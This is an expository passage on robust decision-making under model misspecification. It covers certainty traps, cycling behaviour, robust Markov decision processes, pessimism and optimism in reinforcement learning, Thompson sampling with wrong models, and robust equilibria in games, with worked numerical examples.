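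The first condition is essential, as Battigalli and colleagues show with a counterexample. An agent can bet aggressively, bet conservatively or not bet, and gives equal weight to a good and a bad model. The aggressive bet pays 10 with a probability of 0.9 under the good model and 0.1 under the bad one, and otherwise pays nothing. The conservative bet always pays 5 under the good model and 4 under the bad one, so trying it once reveals which model is true. Not betting pays 4.2. Suppose the good model is true. A neutral agent that ignores the future starts with the aggressive bet, and if that bet fails, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening, the agent never bets again. A moderately averse agent starts with the conservative bet, learns which model is true, and bets aggressively from the second round on. Caution helps here because the less ambiguous bet is also the more informative one.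 Battigalli and colleagues think this combination is unlikely in applications, but a cheap pilot study or a small trial order has both qualities.

An agent that dislikes ambiguity does little to reduce it in these problems, because it can learn only by taking the ambiguous action, which it dislikes. The same agent would often pay more than an ambiguity-neutral one for a report that settled the question. Battigalli and colleagues point to a laboratory study by Christopher Anderson (2012), in which subjects experimented less than ambiguity-neutral people willing to pay the same amounts for information would have.

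### An entry fee

The results on certainty traps concern ambiguity, but doubt about a single model can have the same effect. Take the firm described earlier, which chooses an output a of at least zero and earns ay − a²/2, where y is a margin whose mean it doesn't know. Suppose it must now also pay 0.02 in every round it produces, and sees y only in those rounds. The true mean of y is 0.5 and its variance is 1.

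The firm uses the average margin so far, m, as the mean of its reference model. Its best output is m/(1+κ), which has a robust value of m²/(2(1+κ)) before the fee, so it stays in business only if m exceeds √(0.04(1+κ)). Leaving is always a mistake, because even the firm with κ = 4, which produces very little, would earn 0.025 a round after the fee if it used the true mean.

| Concern κ | Lowest average margin at which it stays | Chance that it quits after one draw | Chance that it ever quits |
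|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 38% | 64% |
| 1 | 0.28 | 41% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.45 | 48% | 93% |

After one draw, doubt adds at most ten percentage points to the risk of quitting. The difference grows because the firm rechecks its average after every round, and a cautious firm will leave after only a slightly disappointing run. A firm that has left sees no more margins, so it never corrects its estimate. But if the true mean were 0.1, production would not be worth the fee, and the cautious firm would benefit from leaving sooner.

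The table keeps κ fixed. Under the sophisticated rule, a firm that has left would become less concerned about misspecification over time, because all its models predict that it will see nothing while it is out. A firm that left with an estimate of 0.3 because κ was 4 would eventually come back. A firm that left with an estimate of 0.1 would not, since it would stay out even with no doubt. If doubt fades in this way, the agent can recover from mistakes caused by doubt but not from those caused by a false belief.

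### Why behaviour may cycle

An agent that leaves because of doubt and returns when the doubt fades may keep doing so forever. Suppose the agent in the coin game sees a toss only when it bets. While it bets on tails, the poor results raise its concern until it stops. While it stays out, its models fit everything it observes, so its concern falls until it bets again. In the long run, it bets just often enough to keep κ at the break-even level of 0.405. The misfit while it bets is 0.081, so it bets in a fraction 5c of rounds, for any c below 0.2. With c = 0.1, it bets on tails half the time and loses 0.1 a round on average, whereas an agent that saw every toss would stay out and lose nothing.

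Lanzani proves that such a balance exists for every positive c. If the share of time that a sophisticated agent spends on each action settles, three conditions must hold. The agent's beliefs include only the models that fit best on average over the mix of actions, κ equals the average misfit divided by c, and every action in the mix is a robust best reply. The taxpayer who settles on neither income is another example. She earns the higher income about 81 per cent of the time with c = 2, and about 21 per cent with c = 1.

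His main application is a central bank that chooses between an aggressive monetary policy, which accepts higher inflation to lower unemployment, and a conservative one. The bank's model gets the average effects right but overlooks that the aggressive policy also makes inflation more variable. If the bank trusts the model, it prefers the aggressive policy, but the model then fits the swings in inflation badly and the bank's concern about misspecification rises. It switches to the conservative policy, whose results match the model exactly, and its confidence eventually returns. If c is low enough, neither policy can last. The more the aggressive policy lowers unemployment, the more time the bank spends on it.

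Nyarko's monopolist, described earlier, also keeps switching forever, but she does so because her beliefs about demand change. The bank can keep switching even if its beliefs about the economy stay fixed, because its trust in them rises and falls. Lanzani relates this mechanism to the cycles in American monetary policy that Sargent documented. Those cycles are consistent with the mechanism but don't establish it, since changing beliefs can also produce them.

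Lanzani argues that an agent that noticed the pattern would have little reason to break it, because in the long run it is almost indifferent between the actions it alternates. But this indifference is based on robust value, not actual payoffs. The agent that bets on tails half the time is indifferent between betting and staying out, even though betting actually loses 0.2 a round.

### Two questions that separate the cases

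Whether doubt corrects an error or entrenches it depends largely on whether the agent still receives useful data after it switches to the safe action, and on whether its doubt lowers the value of its usual action or only the value of the alternatives.

| | Doubt lowers the value of the habit | Doubt lowers the value of the alternatives only |
|---|---|---|
| The safe action still produces data | The agent that sees every toss gives up its losing bet | Data reveal what the alternatives are worth, and the caution has no lasting effect |
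| The safe action produces no data | The firm leaves a profitable market; the agent that sees only its own bets may cycle | The player keeps to the low stakes and the monopolist to the low price |

Correction is most likely when the agent sees all the data and doubts her habitual action. Even then it is not certain, since the buyer who neglects correlation meets both conditions and ends up worse off. Doubt helps only if the safer action is also the better one.

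Entrenchment is strongest in the bottom right corner, where the agent trusts whatever it has tried. This trust is reasonable if the world stays the same. If the agent doubted even confirmed beliefs, perhaps because conditions might change, it would also value its habits less, and more fear could then make it more willing to abandon them.

Even a patient agent can stay in the bottom right corner. Testing the high price on one customer would cost the monopolist at most 4.5, and a sale would raise her earnings from each later customer by 5.1. But if she applies maxmin to her whole plan, she will not run the test, however many customers remain. In her worst case nobody ever pays the high price, so she loses 4.5 on the test and gains nothing later.

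## Pessimism and optimism in reinforcement learning

Computer scientists would say that the monopolist who never tests the high price fails to explore. They study such problems in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from experience which actions bring high rewards. They advise an agent that can only use existing data to lower its estimates of the value of actions it knows little about, and an agent that can still gather data to raise them. Both rules are meant for an agent with too little data, but an agent with a wrong model may have plenty.

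### Robust Markov decision processes

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. In each period the agent observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s,a). The next state s′ then occurs with probability P(s′|s,a), whatever happened earlier. If the agent knows P and has discount factor β, the value V(s) of being in state s satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + β Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) }.

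In the robust version the agent has a set U(s,a) of possible transition probabilities and plans for the worst of them:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + β × min over p in U(s,a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) }.

Robust Markov decision processes go back to Satia and Lave (1973), and were developed by Iyengar (2005) and by Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005). *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) credits Iyengar with proving the robust Bellman equation. It also studies a version of the robust Markov decision process that replaces the uncertainty set with a penalty. When the penalty is based on relative entropy, this version works like Hansen and Sargent's multiplier criterion.

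The equation is easy to solve because it assumes rectangularity, which means that the adversary chooses p separately for every state and action, as in the bus manager's problem. The agent can start from any guess for V, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most β. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that this property fails without rectangularity.

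Without the assumption, computing even a fixed policy's worst case can be intractable. Grand-Clément (2026) shows this in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* by adapting a proof by Joel Goh and colleagues. In the proof, a traveller moves between n towns joined by one-way roads, starting at home and earning 1 for each period she spends there. An adversary chooses the probability of each road, but its choices at different towns are linked because the probabilities of arriving in any town must add up to one, as the probabilities of leaving it do. The most the adversary can do to keep her away from home is send her through every other town before she returns, which gives her a total of 1/(1 − βⁿ), where β is the discount factor. It can do this only if the roads allow a round tour that visits each town once. Computing the worst case would therefore reveal whether such a tour exists, a problem that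 no known method solves quickly in general.

Another of Grand-Clément's examples can be used to show what rectangularity costs. Every second period, an agent comes to a room with two doors. One leads to a prize of 1 and the other to nothing. The agent doesn't know which is which, but the prize is always behind the same door. With β = 0.9, its worst-case value depends on what the adversary may do:

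- If the adversary must choose one door for good, the agent tosses a coin on the first visit, sees the result, and opens the right door from then on. This is worth 4.29.
- If the adversary may move the prize before each visit, the agent can only toss a coin every time. This is worth 2.37.
- If the adversary may choose separately for each action, as rectangularity allows, it leaves both doors empty. The room is worth 0.

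The rectangular agent has no reason to explore because it plans as if past observations carried no information about the future, as with Epstein and Schneider's rectangular sets of priors.

Researchers have looked for milder assumptions, and *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) lists two. One lets the adversary choose separately for each state but links its choices across actions, as in the second case above. The other makes all the transition probabilities depend on a small number of shared factors. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the example of a single budget for the whole model. This would be less cautious than a separate budget for every state and action, but it is not rectangular.

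### Old records and new trials

Robust planning starts from a reference model, which the agent usually has to estimate. Suppose the agent can choose between an option that always gives a reward of 0.5 and another whose true average reward is 0.7. It has tried the second option four times and received an average of 0.4. The margin of error for this estimate after n trials is 1/√n, which is 0.5 here.

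A pessimist values the second option at 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. It takes the sure 0.5, gets no new data, and never returns. An agent that trusted its average of 0.4 would never return either. An optimist values the option at its upper confidence bound, 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, and tries it again. As trials accumulate, the average normally rises towards 0.7 and the optimist stays with the better option. If the option truly paid only 0.3, the optimist would give it up after about 25 more trials, at a total cost of about 5. In a long game this is a small price for the chance of gaining 0.2 in every later round. (Standard algorithms also let the margin of a neglected option grow slowly with time, so that a run of bad luck can't rule it out for good.)

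A short argument shows why the source of the data matters. Suppose every option's true payoff lies within its margin of the agent's estimate.

- The optimist's choice has the highest upper bound, which is at least as high as the best option's true payoff. The choice itself pays at most two margins less than its upper bound. So the optimist loses at most twice the margin of the option it chooses.
- The pessimist's choice pays at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best option's lower bound. So the pessimist loses at most twice the margin of the best option.

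An optimistic agent that learns by acting can lose a lot only on an option with a wide margin of error, and each trial of that option narrows the margin. Adding up the bound of 2/√n on the loss from the nth trial gives a total of at most 4√T over T trials for each uncertain option. This total shortfall from the best choice, called regret, grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round goes to zero.

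An agent learning from a fixed set of records cannot narrow its margins of error by collecting more data. Suppose one option has won 70 per cent of 400 trials, and twenty others, which truly win 30 per cent of the time, have had four trials each. There is an 83 per cent chance that at least one of the twenty won three or four times, and an agent that compares only averages will then prefer it. An optimistic agent does even worse, because it adds a margin of 0.5 to its estimates for the barely tested options and only 0.05 to its estimate for the well-tested one. It is almost certain to choose a bad option and keep choosing it. A pessimistic agent subtracts these margins instead, so it values the well-tested option at 0.65 and the others at no more than 0.5, and chooses correctly.

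In 2021, Jin, Yang and Wang argued for pessimism in Markov decision processes. A pessimistic agent needs good data only about the best course of action, whereas a non-pessimistic agent can be misled by any action it has poor data about.

Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, cover both attitudes with one formula. Their agent has a probability distribution over the unknown transition probabilities and judges each action by a chosen percentile of what it might be worth. Once data are plentiful, this shifts the estimated value of the next state by an average of about

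z × s/√n,

where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state and s is the standard deviation of the next state's value. The number z is −1.64 at the 5th percentile, 0 at the median and 1.64 at the 95th. A low percentile therefore makes the agent a pessimist and a high one makes it an optimist, and in both cases the shift disappears as n grows.

### Errors that do not shrink

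The margin should vanish as data accumulates if the only error is sampling error, but not if the model is misspecified. Suppose the uncertain option pays 0.8 on weekdays and 0.2 at weekends, but the agent's model gives it a single average payoff. A pessimistic agent with records from 10,000 weekdays has a margin of 0.01 and values the option at 0.79. It therefore takes the option at the weekend too, and gets 0.2 instead of the 0.5 that the other option pays.

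An optimist that learns by acting sees all seven days, so its estimate settles at 0.63. It then takes the option every day, whereas an agent that switched to the sure 0.5 at weekends would average 0.71. The optimist keeps losing about 0.09 a day, so its regret grows in proportion to T. A pessimist with the same data would do the same. With enough data, both agents behave like the naive learner and make the same errors.

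A robust agent can keep an allowance for model error that does not depend on n. If the agent with the weekday records subtracted a further 0.3, it would value the option at 0.49 and decline it. It would avoid the weekend loss but give up 0.3 on every weekday.

Low regret is therefore reassuring only if the standard of comparison is good. Zhu and Han treat choosing a model as a bandit problem in which each candidate model is an option, and their learner has sublinear regret. But it settles on the best-fitting model, which can still be false.

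### Thompson sampling with two wrong models

Thompson sampling explores without adding a margin. In every round the agent draws one of its models at random, with probabilities equal to their current weights. It takes the action that would be best if that model were true, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The method works well when the true model is on the list. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, classify what happens when the agent has two options and two models that may both be wrong. If the models recommend different options, the outcome depends on which model fits each option's payoffs better in relative entropy:

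- If each model fits better on the option it recommends, the agent eventually locks into one option.
- If one model fits better on both options, its weight goes to one.
- If each model fits worse on the option it recommends, the weights fluctuate forever and the agent keeps switching.

The earlier payoffs of 0.7 and 0.5 can illustrate the lock-in. Let the payoffs of both options now be normally distributed with a variance of 1, and suppose the agent has these two models:

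| | Average of option 1 | Average of option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Model A | 0.7 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Each model correctly estimates the value of the option it recommends and underestimates the other's by 0.5. While the agent takes option 2, the data favour model B, which recommends option 2. Eventually the agent settles permanently on either option 1, which is best, or option 2, which loses 0.2 a round.

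Dai and colleagues show how to compute the chance of each outcome. Let u be the probability of locking into option 1, given the current weights. Then u is the only function of the weights that equals its own average value after one more round and approaches 0 as model A loses all its weight and 1 as model A gains all of it.

In the example, the models' errors are symmetric, so the weight on model A stays the same on average from one round to the next. It has to end at 0 or 1, so the chance that it ends at 1 equals its starting value. An agent that starts with equal weights has a 50 per cent chance of locking into the worse option, and one that starts with a weight of 0.8 on model B has an 80 per cent chance of doing so.

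If option 1 truly paid 0.6, model A would fit less well, and an agent with equal starting weights would lock into option 1 only about one time in three. (An appendix to the paper gives a shortcut formula for this probability, which here would yield 0.625. That formula actually gives the weight on model A at which the evidence for the two models balances on average.)

More exploration would not solve the problem, because exploration corrects an error only if the agent's models can represent what it finds. Suppose the agent picks an option at random in a tenth of the rounds. Once it is nearly sure of model B, it takes option 2 in 95 per cent of rounds and option 1 in the other 5 per cent. With the original payoffs, each trial of option 2 shifts the log odds towards model B by 0.125 on average, and each trial of option 1 shifts them back by the same amount. Because the agent tries option 2 far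 more often, it stays nearly sure of B even after trying option 1 thousands of times. An agent that kept a separate average for each option would need only a few hundred trials to learn that option 1 has the higher average payoff.

Dai and colleagues apply their classification to a monopolist who considers two linear demand curves with the same wrong slope. If she overestimates how strongly customers respond to price, she settles on one price, which may be the wrong one. If she underestimates their response, she may switch between a high and a low price forever. At the high price, she sells less than either curve predicts, which favours the curve under which the low price is optimal. At the low price, she sells more than either curve predicts, which favours the curve under which the high price is optimal.

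With more models, permanent fluctuation among all of them seems to be rare, because it requires a set of weights at which the average evidence for and against every model balances. Dai and colleagues calculate that if the direction of the evidence is random and symmetric, such weights exist for m models with probability 2^(1−m), which is one in 512 for ten models. More typically, some models drop out and the agent is left with a shorter list, which may still contain only wrong ones.

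### Exploring in order to find a robust policy

An agent can be pessimistic about model error and optimistic about sampling error at the same time. He et al. do this for an agent that trains in one environment and must act in another that may differ. For each action, their algorithm computes the robust value from the estimated transition probabilities and adds a bonus that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action. The robust value protects against a change of environment, and the bonus leads the agent to try actions it has rarely taken.

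To measure regret, He and colleagues use each policy's robust value, which is its value in the worst case, and calculate how far it falls short of the best achievable robust value. After K practice runs, the total regret grows like √K, as it does for an ordinary optimistic algorithm, but it is multiplied by √C, where C is the largest factor by which the worst-case environment can make any state more common than it is during practice. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on C in general. In their hardest problems, the agent has to know what to do in a state that it almost never sees during practice. C is then 4^A, where A is the number of actions, and the regret is of the order of 2^A × √K.

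How serious this is depends on how the agent measures distance between models. Suppose a state has a probability of one in a million in practice, and the adversary has a budget of 0.1. It can raise that probability to

- 10 per cent if the budget limits total variation
- about 1.2 per cent if it limits relative entropy
- about 0.03 per cent if it limits the χ² divergence.

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, obtain bounds for relative entropy and χ² without assuming that C is small. A rough calculation shows why χ² allows this. A state with probability q occurs about Kq times in K runs, so the agent's estimates there have errors of about 1/√(Kq). An adversary with a budget of σ can raise the state's probability to about √(σq). Multiplying the error by this probability gives about √(σ/K), which does not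 depend on q because the larger errors at rarer states are offset by the smaller probabilities the adversary can give them.

This reasoning fails for relative entropy, because the adversary can raise the probability of a very rare state much further. Ghosh and colleagues remark that rarely visited states cause no difficulty under either measure, but their bound for relative entropy has the smallest transition probability in its denominator. Their results seem compatible with the hard problems of He and colleagues, because in those problems either this probability is tiny or the χ² budget is enormous. The bound for relative entropy also contains the factor exp(2H²), where H is the number of steps in each run, and this factor is about 66 million for three steps. Their lower bound has no such factor, and the gap between the two bounds remains open.

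The experiments so far are small. He et al. trained robust and ordinary agents on a problem with five states, five actions and three steps, then altered the environment by increasing amounts. The ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply, and every robust agent beat it once the alteration exceeded 0.6 on their scale. On Frozen Lake, a standard test in which the agent must cross ice without falling into holes, the robust agents did better in most cases.

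Song and colleagues object that an agent with large early bonuses is not cautious while it learns. The bonus in the theorem for total variation supports this objection. In a problem of the size just described, with 10,000 runs and 90 per cent confidence, the bonus alone exceeds the highest possible total reward until the agent has tried an action in the opening state about 5,700 times. In that state, the robust estimate does not affect the agent's choice among actions it has tried fewer times than this.

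Their own agent starts as a pessimist and becomes an optimist. In episode k it judges an action at the percentile

1 − δ × v × ln(2k)/√k,

or at a chosen minimum if that is higher. Here v is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, relative to the average over all states and actions, and δ is a constant. With δ = 1, the agent judges an action with an average number of trials at about the 5th percentile in episode 10, the 47th in episode 100 and the 76th in episode 1,000. In episode 100 it would judge an action with a tenth as many trials at the 95th. Such an agent might at first leave the option that had averaged 0.4 over four trials, but it would come back to it later.

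Song and colleagues prove that the agent's regret grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors, relative to both the best policy for the true environment and the best cautious policy. But they average regret over a prior that covers every possible set of transition probabilities between known states. The agent's caution is therefore about sampling error, and it fades even if the states omit something important, such as the day of the week.

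The agents of He and colleagues and of Ghosh and colleagues keep a fixed allowance for model error. Someone has to choose its size in advance, and unlike Lanzani's κ, it does not grow when the model fits badly. Both methods also assume rectangularity and keep a separate estimate for every state and action. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) addresses problems too large for separate estimates, and *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) extends optimistic robust planning to several agents.

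The regret bounds of He and colleagues and of Ghosh and colleagues guarantee good worst-case performance within the chosen set, but they do not limit the loss if the agent finally acts in an environment outside that set. They also do not show that the agent would notice, since exploring the practice environment cannot reveal how another environment differs from it.

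## Games between players who doubt their models of each other

A player in a game needs a model of how the other players will behave, and their behaviour can change. If she doubts her model and plays cautiously, they may react to her caution, sometimes by doing exactly what she feared. The coin in the earlier examples, by contrast, lands heads 60 per cent of the time whatever the agent bets.

In an example game from Formenti, player 1 chooses H or T while player 2 chooses L or R. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

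| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: H | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: T | ½, 0 | ½, 1 |

Player 1 prefers H to T if she thinks player 2 is more likely to play L than R. Player 2 prefers L if she plays H and R if she plays T. The game has three Nash equilibria, which are (H, L), (T, R) and a mixed one in which each player chooses each action half the time. If player 1 fears R, she can hedge with T, which pays her ½ whatever player 2 does. But R is his best reply to T, so her hedge leads him to play the action she feared, even though he would have preferred L if she had played H.

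### Earlier models of strategic doubt

Dow and Werlang (1994), in *Nash Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, let players hold beliefs that need not add up to one. Such a belief, called a capacity, assigns every set of actions a number between 0 and 1, and never assigns a larger set a lower number. A player values an action by its Choquet expected utility, which is the action's worst payoff plus each step up to the next higher payoff, multiplied by the capacity of the set of opposing actions that yield at least that higher payoff. The support of a capacity is a smallest set of actions whose complement has capacity zero. An equilibrium is a pair of capacities, one about each player's actions, such that every action in the support of either capacity maximises the Choquet expected utility of the player who would take it.

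If player 1 gives L a capacity of 0.4 and R a capacity of 0, she expects L but has little confidence in it. H is then worth 0.4 to her, so she prefers T. The outcome (H, L) is an equilibrium only if her confidence in L is at least one half.

Dow and Werlang prove that an equilibrium exists for any degree of uncertainty aversion. They also show that players may choose the action with the best worst case even when no reasoning about rational opponents would justify it. Suppose a bet pays 10 if the opponent takes an action that is always better for him and loses 10 if he takes the other, while a sure alternative pays 9. A player who is certain her opponent is rational takes the bet. If her confidence is 0.9, she values the bet at −10 + 0.9 × 20 = 8 and takes the sure 9.

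In Lo's *Equilibrium in Beliefs Under Uncertainty* (1995), each player has a closed, convex set of probability distributions over the others' actions and chooses by maxmin. In a beliefs equilibrium, every distribution over player i's actions that another player considers possible must be a best mixed strategy for player i, given player i's own set. If (H, L) is a Nash equilibrium and L is player 2's only best reply to H, then when player 2 is sure of H, player 1's set can contain only L. (H, L) therefore remains an equilibrium however much player 1 dislikes ambiguity. Players can doubt which of several best replies an opponent will choose, but not that he will choose one of them.

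Lo also points out that a player may think her opponents' choices are linked, for instance because they are all professors of economics. In one of his examples, player 3 can take an action that pays 3 if the other two mismatch in one way, pays 4 if they mismatch in the other, and loses 10 otherwise. If she thinks the two mismatches are equally likely and nothing else can happen, the action's expected payoff is 3.5. If she thinks each opponent tosses a separate fair coin, it is −3.25, even though each opponent's probability of choosing each action is the same in both cases. A player with two or more opponents can therefore be right about how each one behaves and still be badly wrong about how they behave together. Formenti's players guard against such errors too.

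In a robust game, players are unsure of the payoffs. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) restates Aghassi and Bertsimas's 2006 definition, in which each player's strategy must be a best response to the others' strategies under the worst-case value of an unknown payoff parameter. If player 1 knows only that her payoff from (H, L) is between 0.4 and 1.6, she plays T even when she is certain that player 2 will play L. If the range is 0.6 to 1.4, she plays H. The range comes from outside the game, so it does not change with the players' behaviour.

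### An equilibrium that doubt breaks

Formenti applies the theory of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues to games. Players from large populations are matched at random. A mixed action describes the share of a population that chooses each action, so individual players don't randomize to hedge. After each game, a player receives some feedback about what the others did. She has a set of structured conjectures about their behaviour, and she evaluates each action by finding its robust value under each conjecture and combining these values with a minimum, an average or some other rule.

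A self-confirming equilibrium under model misspecification is a profile of population shares in which every action in use meets two conditions, for some set of conjectures:

- the action has the highest value for a player who holds those conjectures and doubts them
- each conjecture predicts exactly the feedback that players of this action receive

The set need not include the truth. The second condition is stricter than the one in Berk–Nash equilibrium, which accepts the best-fitting models even if they fit badly.

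Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming in the ordinary sense, since players can simply hold correct beliefs. This remains true if they are averse to ambiguity, but Formenti shows that it fails if they fear misspecification. Suppose that both players in his game see each other's actions, so that their conjectures must be correct, and that the adversary pays the squared change in the probability of an action. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, L has a probability of ½, and the robust value of H is

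min over p of { p + (p − ½)² } = ¼.

The adversary lowers the probability of L to 0 and incurs a penalty of ¼. T is still worth ½, because its payoff does not depend on what player 2 does. The two actions were worth the same when player 1 had no doubts about the model, but now everyone in the role of player 1 prefers T, so the original strategies are no longer an equilibrium.

Formenti therefore defines a robust Nash equilibrium, in which every action that is played has the highest robust value when the reference model is the others' true behaviour. In this game, a new mixed equilibrium replaces the old one. Player 1 is now indifferent when three quarters of the second population play L, which gives H a robust value of ¾ − ¼ = ½. Half of the first population must still play H to keep player 2 indifferent. Player 1's true average payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.625 because she now needs better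 odds to be willing to play H, while player 2's stays at 0.5.

A robust Nash equilibrium exists whenever the penalty is a continuous function of the two distributions. The proof replaces each player's payoff with the average robust value of the actions in that player's mix. This average is linear in the player's own shares and changes continuously with everyone else's, so a standard fixed-point theorem applies. Relative entropy is not continuous in the two distributions, but Formenti proves existence separately for that case. Every robust Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming under misspecification, whatever feedback the players receive. The two concepts coincide when players see everything.

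### More feedback and more fear

Better feedback rules out conjectures, so it can remove equilibria but not add them. If players see only their own payoffs, there can be an equilibrium in which everyone in the second population plays L, while 70 per cent of the first population play H and 30 per cent play T. Those who play T always receive ½, so they learn nothing about player 2's action and can go on believing that he plays R. If they saw his action, they would switch to H and this equilibrium would disappear.

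Greater fear of misspecification can remove an equilibrium, unlike greater ambiguity aversion, which adds equilibria in the status quo result that Battigalli and colleagues proved in 2015. Formenti's counterexample multiplies the squared penalty by λ, so a smaller λ means greater fear. At (H, L), the robust value of H is ¾ if λ is 1, so player 1 keeps playing it. If λ is below ½, the adversary moves all the probability to R, and H is worth λ. Player 1 then prefers T, so (H, L) is no longer an equilibrium.

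The outcome (T, R) is still a robust Nash equilibrium. Player 1 values T at ½ and H at 0, and player 2 values R at λ and L at 0, so neither wants to switch. No other robust Nash equilibrium remains, because H can never be worth more than λ to player 1. The players lose an outcome worth 1 to each of them and are left with one worth ½ to player 1 and 1 to player 2.

In this game player 1 bears the whole loss, and only her doubt causes it. If she trusted her model, (H, L) would survive however fearful player 2 was. When both players gain from cooperating, one player's doubt can hurt both. Suppose two hunters each get 1 from hunting together and 0 from hunting alone, and either can stay at home for a sure ½. If one hunter's λ is below ½, he stays at home. The other then has no reason to go out, so each gets ½ instead of 1.

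If λ is ¼, a guaranteed payment of ¼ to player 1 whenever she plays H and player 2 plays R raises the robust value of H to ½, which is enough to sustain (H, L). No one ever has to make the payment, because player 2 then always plays L. A better record of cooperation would not help, because player 1 has already seen L every time.

This loss of cooperation depends on player 1 continuing to doubt her models even when they predict perfectly. Formenti studies resting points and keeps λ fixed. Under Lanzani's rule, concern depends on how badly the models fit, so player 1's doubt would fade after a long run of correct predictions and she would keep playing H. A fixed λ makes more sense if an opponent's past behaviour is a poor guide to what he will do next, for example because he could gain from building up trust and then breaking it.

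Doubt may also help players cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they play exactly twice, the usual argument is that both will defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the first. Dow and Werlang show that this backward argument breaks down under uncertainty, because it depends on each player being sure of how the other will reason.

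### Actions believed impossible

Formenti's counterexample works only if the penalty lets the adversary give positive probability to an action nobody plays. The adversary can't do this under relative entropy. At (H, L), player 1's reference model gives R zero probability, so the robust value of H is 1 for every λ above zero. Formenti proves that under relative entropy, or any other penalty with this restriction, every pure Nash equilibrium is also a robust equilibrium.

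A single mistake in a thousand games can remove this protection. Under relative entropy with λ = 0.05, H is worth 1 to player 1 if everyone in the second population plays L, but only about 0.35 if one in a thousand plays R. She then switches to T, which breaks the equilibrium. The mixed Nash equilibrium has no protection, because there the adversary only has to make R more likely. Even at λ = 1, H is worth only about 0.38 there, which is less than T is worth.

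The same limitation led Lanzetti and colleagues to reject relative entropy for games, since it gives no protection against actions outside the equilibrium. Many players most need protection from those actions. For example, a driver who expects a pedestrian to wait worries most that the pedestrian will cross.

### Bringing back the older result

Greater aversion again enlarges the set of equilibria if players observe their own payoffs and the penalty is infinite for any distribution that, under the action being evaluated, would produce different feedback than the conjecture would. The adversary can then choose only distributions that the player could not tell apart from her conjecture by taking that action. Because she would see her payoff, these distributions all give the action the same expected payoff as her conjecture does, so its robust value equals its ordinary expected utility.

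In the example, H always yields 1 against L and 0 against R, so its payoff shows which action player 2 chose. The adversary cannot change the probability of L without changing the feedback, and H is again worth 1. The only remaining ambiguity is about which conjecture is right, so the status quo result applies again and robust Nash equilibrium reduces to Nash equilibrium.

Formenti acknowledges that players who meet these assumptions behave as if they no longer feared misspecification, and that the older result holds again only for this reason.

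### Hedging against behaviour close to equilibrium

Lanzetti and colleagues limit how far the adversary can deviate instead of penalizing it for deviating. In a strategically robust equilibrium, each player's strategy has the best worst-case payoff over all behaviour within a distance ε of what the others actually do. This is a Nash equilibrium when ε is zero. If ε is very large, each player guards against everything the others could do, however unlikely.

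The distance comes from optimal transport, the idea behind the Wasserstein divergences mentioned earlier, so it stays finite for actions that nobody plays. Moving probability between two actions adds more to the distance the more the actions differ. Such equilibria exist under the same assumptions as mixed Nash equilibria.

In one example, a self-driving car approaches a father and daughter who want to cross the road. The car can keep its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. Keeping speed while the family waits is a Nash equilibrium, but if the family crosses, the car's payoff is −50 and the family's is −100. If both are fully cautious, the car stops and the family waits, so nobody moves. The sensible outcome is for the car to slow down and the family to wait. This is a strategically robust equilibrium for a suitable ε, although it is neither a Nash equilibrium nor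 the result of full caution.

Robustness can also raise both players' payoffs. When two actions are a distance of 1 apart, the adversary can shift the probability of either by at most the budget, ε. In the mixed equilibrium of Formenti's game with ε = 0.1, player 1 chooses H 60 per cent of the time and player 2 chooses L 60 per cent of the time. Each is indifferent between the two actions because the other's probability of making that choice might be only 0.5. They therefore coordinate more often than in the Nash equilibrium, and their true average payoffs rise from 0.5 each to 0.56 and 0.52. The outcome (H, L) remains an equilibrium as long as ε is below ½.

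Lanzetti and colleagues call this effect "coordination via robustification" and find it often in their experiments, which include traffic congestion and Cournot competition. In Cournot competition, firms choose quantities and the price depends on total output. In a simple example, two firms produce at no cost, and the price is 1 minus their total output. Each firm fears that its rival will produce up to ε more than it actually does, so each produces (1 − ε)/3.

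| Feared extra output ε | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.120 |
| 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| 0.7 | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.080 |

At ε = 0.25 the firms charge the cartel price without any agreement, and they gain at their customers' expense. Each firm benefits from its rival's caution but loses from its own. If only one firm has an ε of 0.1, its profit falls to 0.098 and its rival's rises to 0.134. So the higher equilibrium payoffs do not give a firm a selfish reason to be cautious. Payoffs rise here because a cautious firm produces less, which helps its rival. In the hunting game, a cautious player stays at home, which hurts the partner.

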